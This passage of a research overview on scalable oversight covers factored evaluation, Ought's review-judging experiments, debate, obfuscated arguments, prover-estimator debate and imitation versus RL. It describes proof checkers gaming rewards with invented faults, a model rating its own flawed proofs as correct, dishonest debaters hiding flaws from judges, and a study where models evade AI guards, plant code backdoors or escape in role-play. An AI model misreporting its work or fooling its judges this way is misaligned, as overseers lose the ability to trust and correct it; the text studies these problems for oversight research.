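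The checker lists any faults it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If their score was *s* and the checker's was *s′*, the checker's reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, as long as it used the required format.

The checker could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to decide whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the first checker's reward by this verdict. The average quality of the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate, although the second checker also judged that quality.

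The two checkers split the evaluation into finding a fault and confirming it, and confirming is the easier part. This let the team automate the labelling of new proofs. For each proof, the system wrote many independent reports and checked every reported fault several times. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed by majority vote, the system gave the proof that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it gave the proof a perfect score. It discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

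The proof writer had to assess its own work as well. Apart from a condition on format, its reward was

*R* = 0.76 *R*_Y + 0.24 *R*_Z

where *R*_Y is the checker's score for the proof and *R*_Z measures how accurate and well supported the self-assessment is. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it can earn 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing.

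For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

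### Ought's reasons for switching

In 2019, Ought gave four reasons for moving from factored cognition to factored evaluation. One was that if experts can already answer a question well, there is no need to rebuild their abilities out of small steps. Later systems support this, since Qwen and DeepSeek's model wrote whole answers without anyone dividing up the work. But Ought added that someone must be able to evaluate what the experts produce. Shao and colleagues report that models trained only on correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted invalid proofs as correct. The team had to build a reliable checker before it could make good use of these models.

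Another reason was that checking is often easier than doing. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a solution takes only 27 steps, one for each row, column and box. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives a similar example. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick.

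The paper also notes an exception for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions or whether salt or sugar is more soluble. To check the answer "sugar", a judge has to find the same two solubilities as someone answering from scratch. Asking for an explanation restores the advantage, because people usually find an explanation easier to check than to produce.

Motwani and colleagues measured this advantage in story writing. Let *G* be the average quality of a model's stories, and *V*(*N*) the average quality of the story it picks from *N* of its own attempts. The model judges better than it writes if *V*(*N*) − *G* is positive for some *N*. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, the stories that Qwen3 models picked beat their ordinary ones more than half the time, even when *N* was 2. The advantage grew with *N* and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for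 a 4-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence for a modest ability, because a model can pick the best of its own attempts without being able to recognise work better than any of them. A judge may need to recognise such work when the expert knows much more than the judge does.

The size of the trees in factored cognition was another reason. To shrink them, Ought considered having experts summarise whole subtrees and adversaries choose which ones to open up, which was already close to factored evaluation. But the new trees also grew large, and one took 195 pieces of work from 22 people over more than two months without reaching a verdict.

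Ought addressed this by having the two experts agree on a single path to explore. If every judge asks six questions, the maximum Ought allowed, a tree with four levels below the root needs 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 judges, while a single path needs five. The experts make this reduction possible because they can tell which branch matters. Tree size is mainly a problem for experiments with people, since distillation can shrink the trees in both methods.

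The last reason was that a demonstration doesn't rank imperfect attempts. If the demonstrator writes "dog, cat", a model that can't reproduce this exactly doesn't learn whether "dog" is better or worse than "dog, chased". Imitation needs a measure of distance from the demonstration, whereas factored evaluation scores each attempt directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* replies that a powerful language model could compute the distance, which might give a fairly rich training signal.

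Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's rating, with nothing to compare against | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
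| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rating answers against a reference measures their distance from a demonstration, and it accounts for 11.3 points of the 15.5-point gap between imitation and the best rubric. So the result supports Ought's claim that a model needs a ranking of its attempts more than it supports the idea that the ranking must come from many small questions. HealthBench grades with rubrics that doctors wrote, which may favour training on rubrics.

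### The cost of a second skill

When Ought switched to factored evaluation, Shah pointed out a drawback. In factored cognition, developers only have to train a model that performs the task, because copies of it serve as the helpers. In factored evaluation, the helpers must be good at evaluating, so developers need either a second model to perform the task or one model that learns to do both. If performing and evaluating require different subquestions, factored cognition would presumably have the advantage.

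This drawback is probably greatest where checking saves the most work. The 27 checks on a Sudoku do little to help in choosing which number to try next, so a model that has mastered them still has nearly everything to learn about solving the puzzle. In the salt and sugar example, answering and checking use the same subquestions, so a single skill is enough, but checking is no easier than answering.

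William_S had a related worry about how learning to choose good moves in an Atari game could make a model better at judging them. His answer was that judging a move also involves search. The overseer might ask for the most useful information about the move's consequences, and RL can train the model to find it, with the overseer's rating of its usefulness as the reward. RL can then improve the model's evaluation of moves as well as its play.

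DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that one model can learn both to write proofs and to check them, but that checking needs its own training. Before Shao and colleagues rewarded honest self-assessment, their proof writer tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate checker easily found faults. Teaching the model to check proofs required expert labels and a second checker, and the team had to combine the two skills in one model again after each round.

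Rubric methods can avoid this by using an existing model as the evaluator. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI models to write the rubrics and judge the answers of a much smaller model. Developers of the strongest model have no stronger one to use. They can use a frozen copy of their own model as the judge, as Motwani and colleagues did, but the copy doesn't improve as the model being trained does.

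## How reliably decomposed evaluation separates good answers from bad

Training on judges' verdicts helps only if the judges usually prefer the better answer. Ought spent much of 2019 testing whether people can pick the better answer when each sees only a small part of the evidence.

### The album review game

In the game about Pitchfork reviews, Ought let the experts tell the judge almost anything, but they could not lie about a quotation or its position in the review. A judge with 650 characters to read and six questions to ask could therefore rely on the quotations, but had to weigh one expert's claims against the other's on everything else.

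Ought wanted to show that judges would consistently pick the honest answer, even against a very strong malicious expert. It couldn't, partly because some games never finished. One game, for instance, still had no verdict after two months, 42 subquestions and 195 assignments.

Ought had also expected participants to discover good ways of questioning the experts as they played. They did find tactics, but many depended on the rules of the game or the style of the reviews, and would be little help in judging advice about eye surgery. Some ideas were more general, though none seemed sufficient alone. One was to split each answer into separate claims and make the experts provide evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts which parts of an answer were likely to mislead, and how likely. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to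 choose between the answers, and then following it.

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, which could let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore planned to use ensembling, giving the same subtask to several people and combining their answers, for example by a vote. It also decided that its own staff would design the strategies and test them on much smaller arguments first.

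### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought published an experiment of this smaller kind, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false, and this opinion served as the correct answer.

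The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the largest arguments, at depth 2, several subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. At depth 1, quotations supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0 there was only the claim.

The judges saw only one step at a time and never saw the review. Some estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Ought combined their estimates with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step looks valid.

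At least four people judged each step, so the rule also had to combine their estimates. Ought set a percentile and a threshold, and a step passed if that percentile of the judges' estimates exceeded the threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%.

The analysis covered 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgements. Without evidence, the judges couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

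For each depth, Ought then looked for the settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the rule accepts, and accuracy is the share of all claims that it classifies correctly.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
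| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, the number of trees that the experts originally built.

At depth 2, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, so one judge could in effect veto a step by rating it below about 23%. This rejected all but one of the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 accepted claims, and one more mistake among them would have reduced it to 0.82.

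A more serious weakness is that Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave worse results at depth 2.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Someone might well have picked the middle row's combination of settings in advance, and four in ten of the claims accepted with it were false. Few combinations gave high accuracy. A developer using the method on new questions would have to choose the settings before knowing which ones work.

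The judges still had some success in telling false claims from true ones. At the 25th percentile, nine trees for false claims contained a step rated below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim. But Ought could not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, which matters because the method is supposed to reach harder questions by adding levels. Some judges at depth 2 also had more to read, up to 600 characters instead of 400.

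The design may also have made the task easier than usual. Ought's own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited trees of depth 2. Wei Dai commented on the forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update. His assessment seems fair, since the experiment shows that isolated judges can catch some bad arguments but gives no reliable estimate of how many.

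### Why judges accepted false claims

To understand the errors, Ought examined individual trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At these settings, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, they had not noticed that important evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". The reviewer was describing immature adults in their twenties. Other parts of the review made this clear, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college. But these clues were spread over perhaps 5,000 characters, and the expert writing the rebuttal could quote only 200 characters.

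If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, Ought describes such cases as

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A judge who sees only the quotation should think the claim is probably true, while a reader of the whole review should think it is almost certainly false. The judge may have made no error in reasoning, and adding more judges would not help because they would all read the same misleading quotation.

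In another tree, the expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its controversial reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was glad to see its politics spread. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing the rebuttal couldn't explain this gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation from the review would point out a flaw in someone else's argument. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words.

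True claims often failed because the evidence was indirect. A reviewer may spend a paragraph describing the small humiliations of a film's heroine in a way that makes the film sound good, though no single sentence praises it. Short quotations from such a paragraph don't convey the praise. In other cases, the experts made mistakes, such as choosing an ambiguous claim or giving it weak support.

Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence because they leave more room for explanation. But under the weakest-link rule, every added step is another chance to reject a true claim.

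### How errors accumulate

Suppose that judges wrongly reject 5% of valid steps, and that these mistakes are independent of each other. A true argument with *n* steps then survives with probability

0.95ⁿ

If judges wrongly reject 5% of valid steps, their errors are independent, and an argument is accepted only when every step is, they will accept 77% of true arguments with 5 steps but 36% of those with 20. To accept 90% of true 20-step arguments, they would have to reduce their error rate to about 0.5%.

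Ensembling can achieve this if the errors really are independent. When three judges vote on a step, they wrongly reject it only if at least two of them make a mistake. The probability of this is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. With five judges, it is about 0.1%. The table shows how often a true argument would survive.

| Steps | One judge per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
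|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 48% | 89% |

Majority voting therefore makes long arguments feasible, though 100 steps with five judges each would take 500 judgements. Giving each judge a veto makes long arguments less feasible, because one mistaken veto is enough to reject a true claim. The trees at depth 2 averaged about 32 judgements each. If each judgement carried a 3% risk of a mistaken veto, a true claim would survive only 38% of the time, close to the 42% recall in the experiment.

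The difficulty is the assumption that judges' errors are independent. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps, which suggests that many of their errors were individual and that voting could remove them. But they also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps whose claims the experts considered false. A majority vote preserves errors that most judges share. A veto rule can catch some of these if one judge is more sceptical than the others, but it also leads to the low recall that Ought observed.

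### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All of these calculations assume that a bad argument contains a step that looks bad to someone. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes bad arguments that contain no such step. Barnes and Christiano had been testing debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides who has won. In their version, people debated physics problems in place of the AI systems. The debaters broke their arguments into claims and focused on one disputed claim at a time, much like the experts in Ought's game.

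Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter many dishonest tactics. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had read the debate only up to that word. They also screened out judges who failed a short test of attention and reasoning. But they found no solution to what they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

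An obfuscated argument is long and has a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere and that any particular step is probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A known test can show that the number has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by choosing a number *X* and claiming both that there are no prime factors below *X* and that there are none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and no one knows an efficient way to do that. The dishonest debater can then divide the ranges in two repeatedly. Almost every small range the judge looks at will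 contain no factors, as the debater claimed.

They also give a general recipe. Let *F* be the false conclusion, and let *A* be some statement that is equally likely to be true or false as far as anyone can tell. The debater claims:

1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

Together, these two claims imply *F*, and exactly one of them is false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true in formal logic. The debater can support each claim with two more in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would miss the false one about 90% of the time.

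The weakest-link rule doesn't rule out such an argument, since each step is 99.9% likely to be true and a sensible judge should accept it. Multiplying the probabilities of all 1,024 steps gives a low score of about 0.36, but an honest argument with as many steps, and as much doubt about each, would get the same score. Barnes and Christiano found no general way for the judge to tell the two apart.

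The RSA example probably wouldn't fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that searching for factors is very hard, whereas the proof behind the test is short enough to check. In the physics debates, however, no such feature distinguished the dishonest arguments, since honest arguments were also long and complicated. Two honest argument trees already had about 30 claims with less than half the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side.

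Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to how experts know things. An expert may be right to trust an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet be able to justify it only through a long chain of steps that a layperson can follow. The expert may be unable to find a flaw in such a chain quickly. They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would probably reveal any flaw. This requires the argument to be fairly short, or to remain correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified with either kind of argument.

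Factored cognition has the same problem. In a reply under the post, one of the researchers explained that amplification can fail if someone splits a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The decomposition may look good until someone unpacks the whole tree of subquestions. But the person splitting the question usually isn't trying to mislead anyone, so such decompositions may be less common than in a debate that one side is trying to win dishonestly.

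### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. In their protocol, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each step is to be true. They call the debater who makes the argument Alice, or the prover, and her opponent Bob, or the estimator. A debate proceeds as follows:

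1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

If Bob's probability for a claim is *p*, Alice's reward for challenging it is

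*s*(*z* − *p*)

where *s* is 1 if she thinks *p* is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high and 0 if she thinks it is about right. At the last level, *z* is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. At earlier levels, *z* comes from Bob's own estimates of the subclaims, so the reward measures whether his estimates fit together. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose that Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims. One of them is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one at random and states that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gains

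0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. She can profit only if she knows something that Bob's estimate doesn't reflect. With an obfuscated argument, she has no such knowledge, because she can't find the flaw either.

Bob could also be dishonest. Suppose the conclusion is true and depends on all ten subclaims. Bob could claim that each subclaim is 90% likely and that exactly one is false, so the conclusion must be false. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. To prevent him from gaining by this, the protocol multiplies the rewards by a factor *ρ* at each lower level. In this example *ρ* is 10, so an error of 0.1 on a subclaim is penalized as much as an error of 1 on the conclusion.

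This factor measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. *ρ* is 1 if any one of ten true subclaims would be enough for the conclusion, and 10 if the conclusion needs all ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies find that a drug works. If two-thirds of them do, a few flawed studies won't change the answer, and *ρ* is 4.

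Alice also receives a small starting reward for agreeing with a random draw from Bob's first estimate. With *d* levels, an honest Alice can then earn at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on average on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. If she lies often, Bob can keep her average reward noticeably lower. The size of this difference affects how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. That number is on the order of *ρ*ᵈ, so three levels need about 64 debates when *ρ* is 4 and about 1,000 when it is 10.

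These results depend on Alice knowing the correct answer to every subquestion in her honest argument and being able to find at least one stable argument. She can divide a claim into only a few parts, because the bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim. The person's judgements at the last level must also be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protection against systematic human errors to future work.

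They prove that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. But their construction uses the true answers, so nobody can run it on questions whose answers aren't already known, and training would have to find a good Bob some other way. An earlier version defined stability using the probability of a subclaim given the others, which caused an error in the theorem's proof. Three new authors found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's own probability, as the July 2026 version does.

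The protocol is cautious. It rejects what Alice offers if she can't find a stable argument, and Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. But Alice may also lose with a correct argument if every step is essential, as in a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such parts of an argument as proofs for a computer to check. For other subjects, the protocol solves only half of the problem that Barnes and Christiano described, because it removes the reward for obfuscation but still doesn't distinguish an obfuscated argument from an equally fragile honest one. Its usefulness would depend on how many important questions have stable arguments, which is unknown.

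### Measurements with AI debaters and judges

Two recent studies measured how well judges evaluate more capable AI systems. Because judges in both studies could read a whole debate instead of a single step, the studies test the ability to judge an expert, which factored evaluation relies on, but not the effect of dividing up the work.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games. In each, a "Guard" tried to supervise a "Houdini" that was trying to evade it. They gave every model separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings are *E*_G and *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

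1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general score was 400 points higher, a gap at which people would prefer its replies about ten times out of eleven. The figures in the latest version are:

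| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also cover oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as they do under the weakest-link rule. If each of five stages succeeded 90% of the time, the whole series would succeed only 59% of the time.

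The trends with model ability were somewhat more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them. This suggests that improving the judge could help even if the debaters also improve. On BoolQ, another set of questions, greater ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to be deceptive, and they note that a model trained to deceive might behave differently. They also assume that the two debaters won't cooperate to fool the judge.

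In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges and several language models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For each question, the judge chose between a true statement and a false one before and after reading the debate. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

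Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people judging alone. When a single AI expert argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% to 48.8%). Disagreement between experts therefore seems to help people, although 57.6% is not far above chance. A weighted vote among several people did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports Ought's early belief in ensembling.

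The benefit was less clear when the question after the debate was about a different aspect of the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had learned something general, but the rise was not statistically significant and may have been due to chance.

Results for AI judges varied. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tried groups of three to seven AI judges, with voting or discussion, but no method significantly improved accuracy. When similar models discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In groups of different models, the opposite happened.

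One likely reason more AI judges didn't help is that they share biases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. Five copies of a model may therefore make the same mistake for the same reason.

The evidence is more favourable when the judge has something definite to check. In their review of earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues report that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently improve on direct answers when there was no such text. Proofs may be another favourable case, since DeepSeek's proof checkers did well by voting on particular faults, even though the votes came from copies of the same model. Film reviews are harder to check because a judge can confirm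 that a quotation is accurate and still misunderstand what the reviewer meant.

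## Imitation and reinforcement learning when the model cannot match its target

The imitation loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the overseer does. A model that can't do this can only approximate the overseer, and what it learns depends on how developers measure the mismatch. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano shows that the result can be the opposite of what anyone wants.

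The essay is about a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Christiano takes seriously the argument that a copycat is safe, but thinks it fails when the system and the user have different abilities. The argument is that a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would.

### A robot that can only stack blocks slowly

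In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time and takes about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person.

Let *q* be the probability that the robot stacks the blocks slowly, so that it fails with probability 1 − *q*. If the person and the robot each make one attempt, they do the same thing only when both fail. The probability of this is

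0.05 × (1 − *q*)

It is highest when *q* is 0, which means that the robot always fails.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how probable each behaviour is for the robot and for the person:

KL(robot‖human) = Σ *P*_robot(*x*) ln[*P*_robot(*x*) / *P*_human(*x*)]

For a robot that always fails, this is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The person never stacks slowly, so if the robot does so even once in a thousand attempts, the sum includes 0.001 × ln(0.001/0), which is infinite.

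Christiano's third measure is how hard it is to tell the robot from the person. Suppose an observer watches one attempt, which is equally likely to come from either. If the robot always fails, the observer's best strategy is to attribute every fast stack to the person and every collapse to the robot, which is right 97.5% of the time. A slow stack would immediately identify the robot.

| | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
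|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person | 5% | 0% |
| KL(robot‖human) | 3.0 nats | Infinite |
| Observer's accuracy in telling them apart | 97.5% | 100% |
| Reward of 1 for each stack that stands | 0 | 1 |

The robot that never succeeds does better in the first three rows. Slow stacking does better only on reward, although the person would obviously prefer it, and the person never demonstrates it.

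Imitation learning usually minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(human‖robot), which averages over the person's behaviour. This is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks quickly. To get a finite number, suppose that the robot has a fixed 0.1% chance of a fast stack. Its loss is then

−0.95 ln 0.001 − 0.05 ln(0.999 − *q*)

The robot can change only the second term, which is smallest when *q* is 0. Training therefore still teaches it to fail.

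The problem usually looks different with language models, because they can give any text some probability. Suppose the overseer works out that a town has 4,317 inhabitants, while the model can tell only that the number is between 4,000 and 4,999. The model's most useful answer would be that range, but the overseer always gives an exact figure. A model that imitates the overseer will learn to give exact figures too, and be right about one time in a thousand. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu of the AI company Thinking Machines mentions that a model can similarly learn another model's style and confidence without its accuracy.

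A measure that treated a slow stack as similar to a fast one would help. One example is the earth mover's distance, which is the least total change needed to turn one pattern of behaviour into another. Suppose that changing a fast stack into a slow one counts as 0.3 and changing either into a collapse counts as 1. A robot that always fails is then 0.95 from the person, and one that always stacks slowly is 0.335 away. But the closest robot, at 0.285, copies the person's mistakes too, stacking slowly 95% of the time and failing the other 5%. Someone also has to choose how much each change counts. For written answers, this means deciding how well one answer substitutes for another, which is much the same work as designing a reward.

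The person could also stack the blocks slowly. This would work here, but the person would have to know what the robot can do. On a complicated task, finding a method that suits the learner may be harder than doing the task.

Christiano's fallback is to maximise a score. Developers can infer a goal from the person's behaviour and train the robot to achieve it, or ask a rater to score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He called this the only response people really understood at the time, but he still hoped to fix direct imitation because maximisation has its own problems.

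A reward also has to account for the trade-off between speed and success. If the robot loses 0.05 for every second beyond three, a slow stack still earns 0.65. If it loses 0.15 per second, a slow stack earns −0.05, so a quick collapse, which earns 0, scores higher. The designer can specify this trade-off in the reward, whereas the robot can't learn it from a demonstrator who always works quickly.

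### How amplification widens the gap

Christiano also considers a simpler objection to the copycat, that the user may not be very good at the task. He proposes that the system instead imitate a person who has help from another AI system, as in amplification. This produces better demonstrations, but they may also be harder to copy.

In an HCH tree with five subquestions per person, the first model has to stand in for 1 person, the second for 6, the third for 31 and the seventh for all 19,531. If the model stays the same size, at some point it will probably be unable to match its target. Training can also fail to produce a match before then, for instance because there are too few examples.

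Realizability is the assumption that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that this often fails in practice because experts use richer representations than the learner. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting loss misspecification error and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. The error depends on both the expert and the set of behaviours available to the learner, so developers would need a more capable model or a demonstrator who is easier to copy to reduce it.

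Imitation can still work well when the model cannot match its target. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) observes that language models, which learn by predicting human writing, perform well even though they probably can't represent the process that produced it. The harm seems to depend on whether an imperfect copy is useful. A model that has learned most of a textbook can answer many questions, but a robot that has learned only the first two-thirds of a fast block-stacking motion will knock the blocks over.

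### Whether both signals lead to the same answer

William Saunders, who posts as William_S, argued in 2019 that imitation and RL would make no difference to the final result under ideal conditions. If *D* is the set of possible answers to a question and *r*(*X*) is the amplified overseer's rating of answer *X*, he claimed that both updates converge on

*X\** = argmax *r*(*X*), over all *X* in *D*

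This is the answer the overseer rates highest, assuming unlimited computation and perfect distillation (the model can learn to give any answer exactly).

With unlimited computation, the search in the imitation update can cover all of *D* and find *X\**. The RL update, REINFORCE, reaches the same answer gradually. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the overseer rates them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average rating is 0.39, so training initially raises the probabilities of the second and third answers. As the third becomes more common, the average rises above 0.5 and training begins to lower the probability of the second. If training continues long enough, only the third answer remains.

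Unlimited computation is a very strong assumption. In a video game with four possible moves, the search needs only four ratings, but there are 27¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁴³) possible 100-character answers using only letters and spaces. William_S also included answers of unlimited length, where there may be no highest-rated answer because the overseer might always prefer a slightly longer one.

The block-stacking problem can't arise if distillation is perfect. Suppose the overseer rates a fast stack at 1, a slow stack at 0.8 and a collapse at 0. A search over every possible behaviour selects the fast stack, which the robot can't copy, so the robot learns nothing useful. RL samples the robot's own attempts and reinforces the slow stack. A search limited to those attempts would also select the slow stack, so the outcome in this case depends on whether the candidates come from the learner.

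William_S recognised that the two updates would differ in practice. He expected imitation to be faster when human demonstrations give the model a good start, because the model doesn't need to explore. Imitation might also produce fewer surprises, since the model would use only processes that people had demonstrated. RL could be faster when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

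Rohin Shah objected that the imitation update's algorithm is really RL because it already searches for the best rating. In another comment, Wei Dai asked why imitation should target *X\** at all. An overseer might deliberately consider only a few answers, perhaps for safety, and choose one that is not the highest-rated overall. A faithful imitator should then reproduce that choice. For example, an overseer might compare three train itineraries and recommend the best of them, though a search through thousands would find one it rates higher. A model trained on the overseer's own answer would learn to copy that recommendation, while Saunders's update would keep searching and find the higher-rated itinerary.

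Saunders replied that the demonstrator could run an unlimited search too. This shows that imitation can lead to *X\**, but not that it must. He added that developers who wanted to limit the search would have to work out what a safe limited search is.

Wei Dai and Shah have the stronger argument about the general case. Even with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, imitation produces the answer the overseer gives, while RL produces the answer the overseer rates highest. These are the same only if the overseer always gives the answer it rates highest.

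### Choosing a signal for each question

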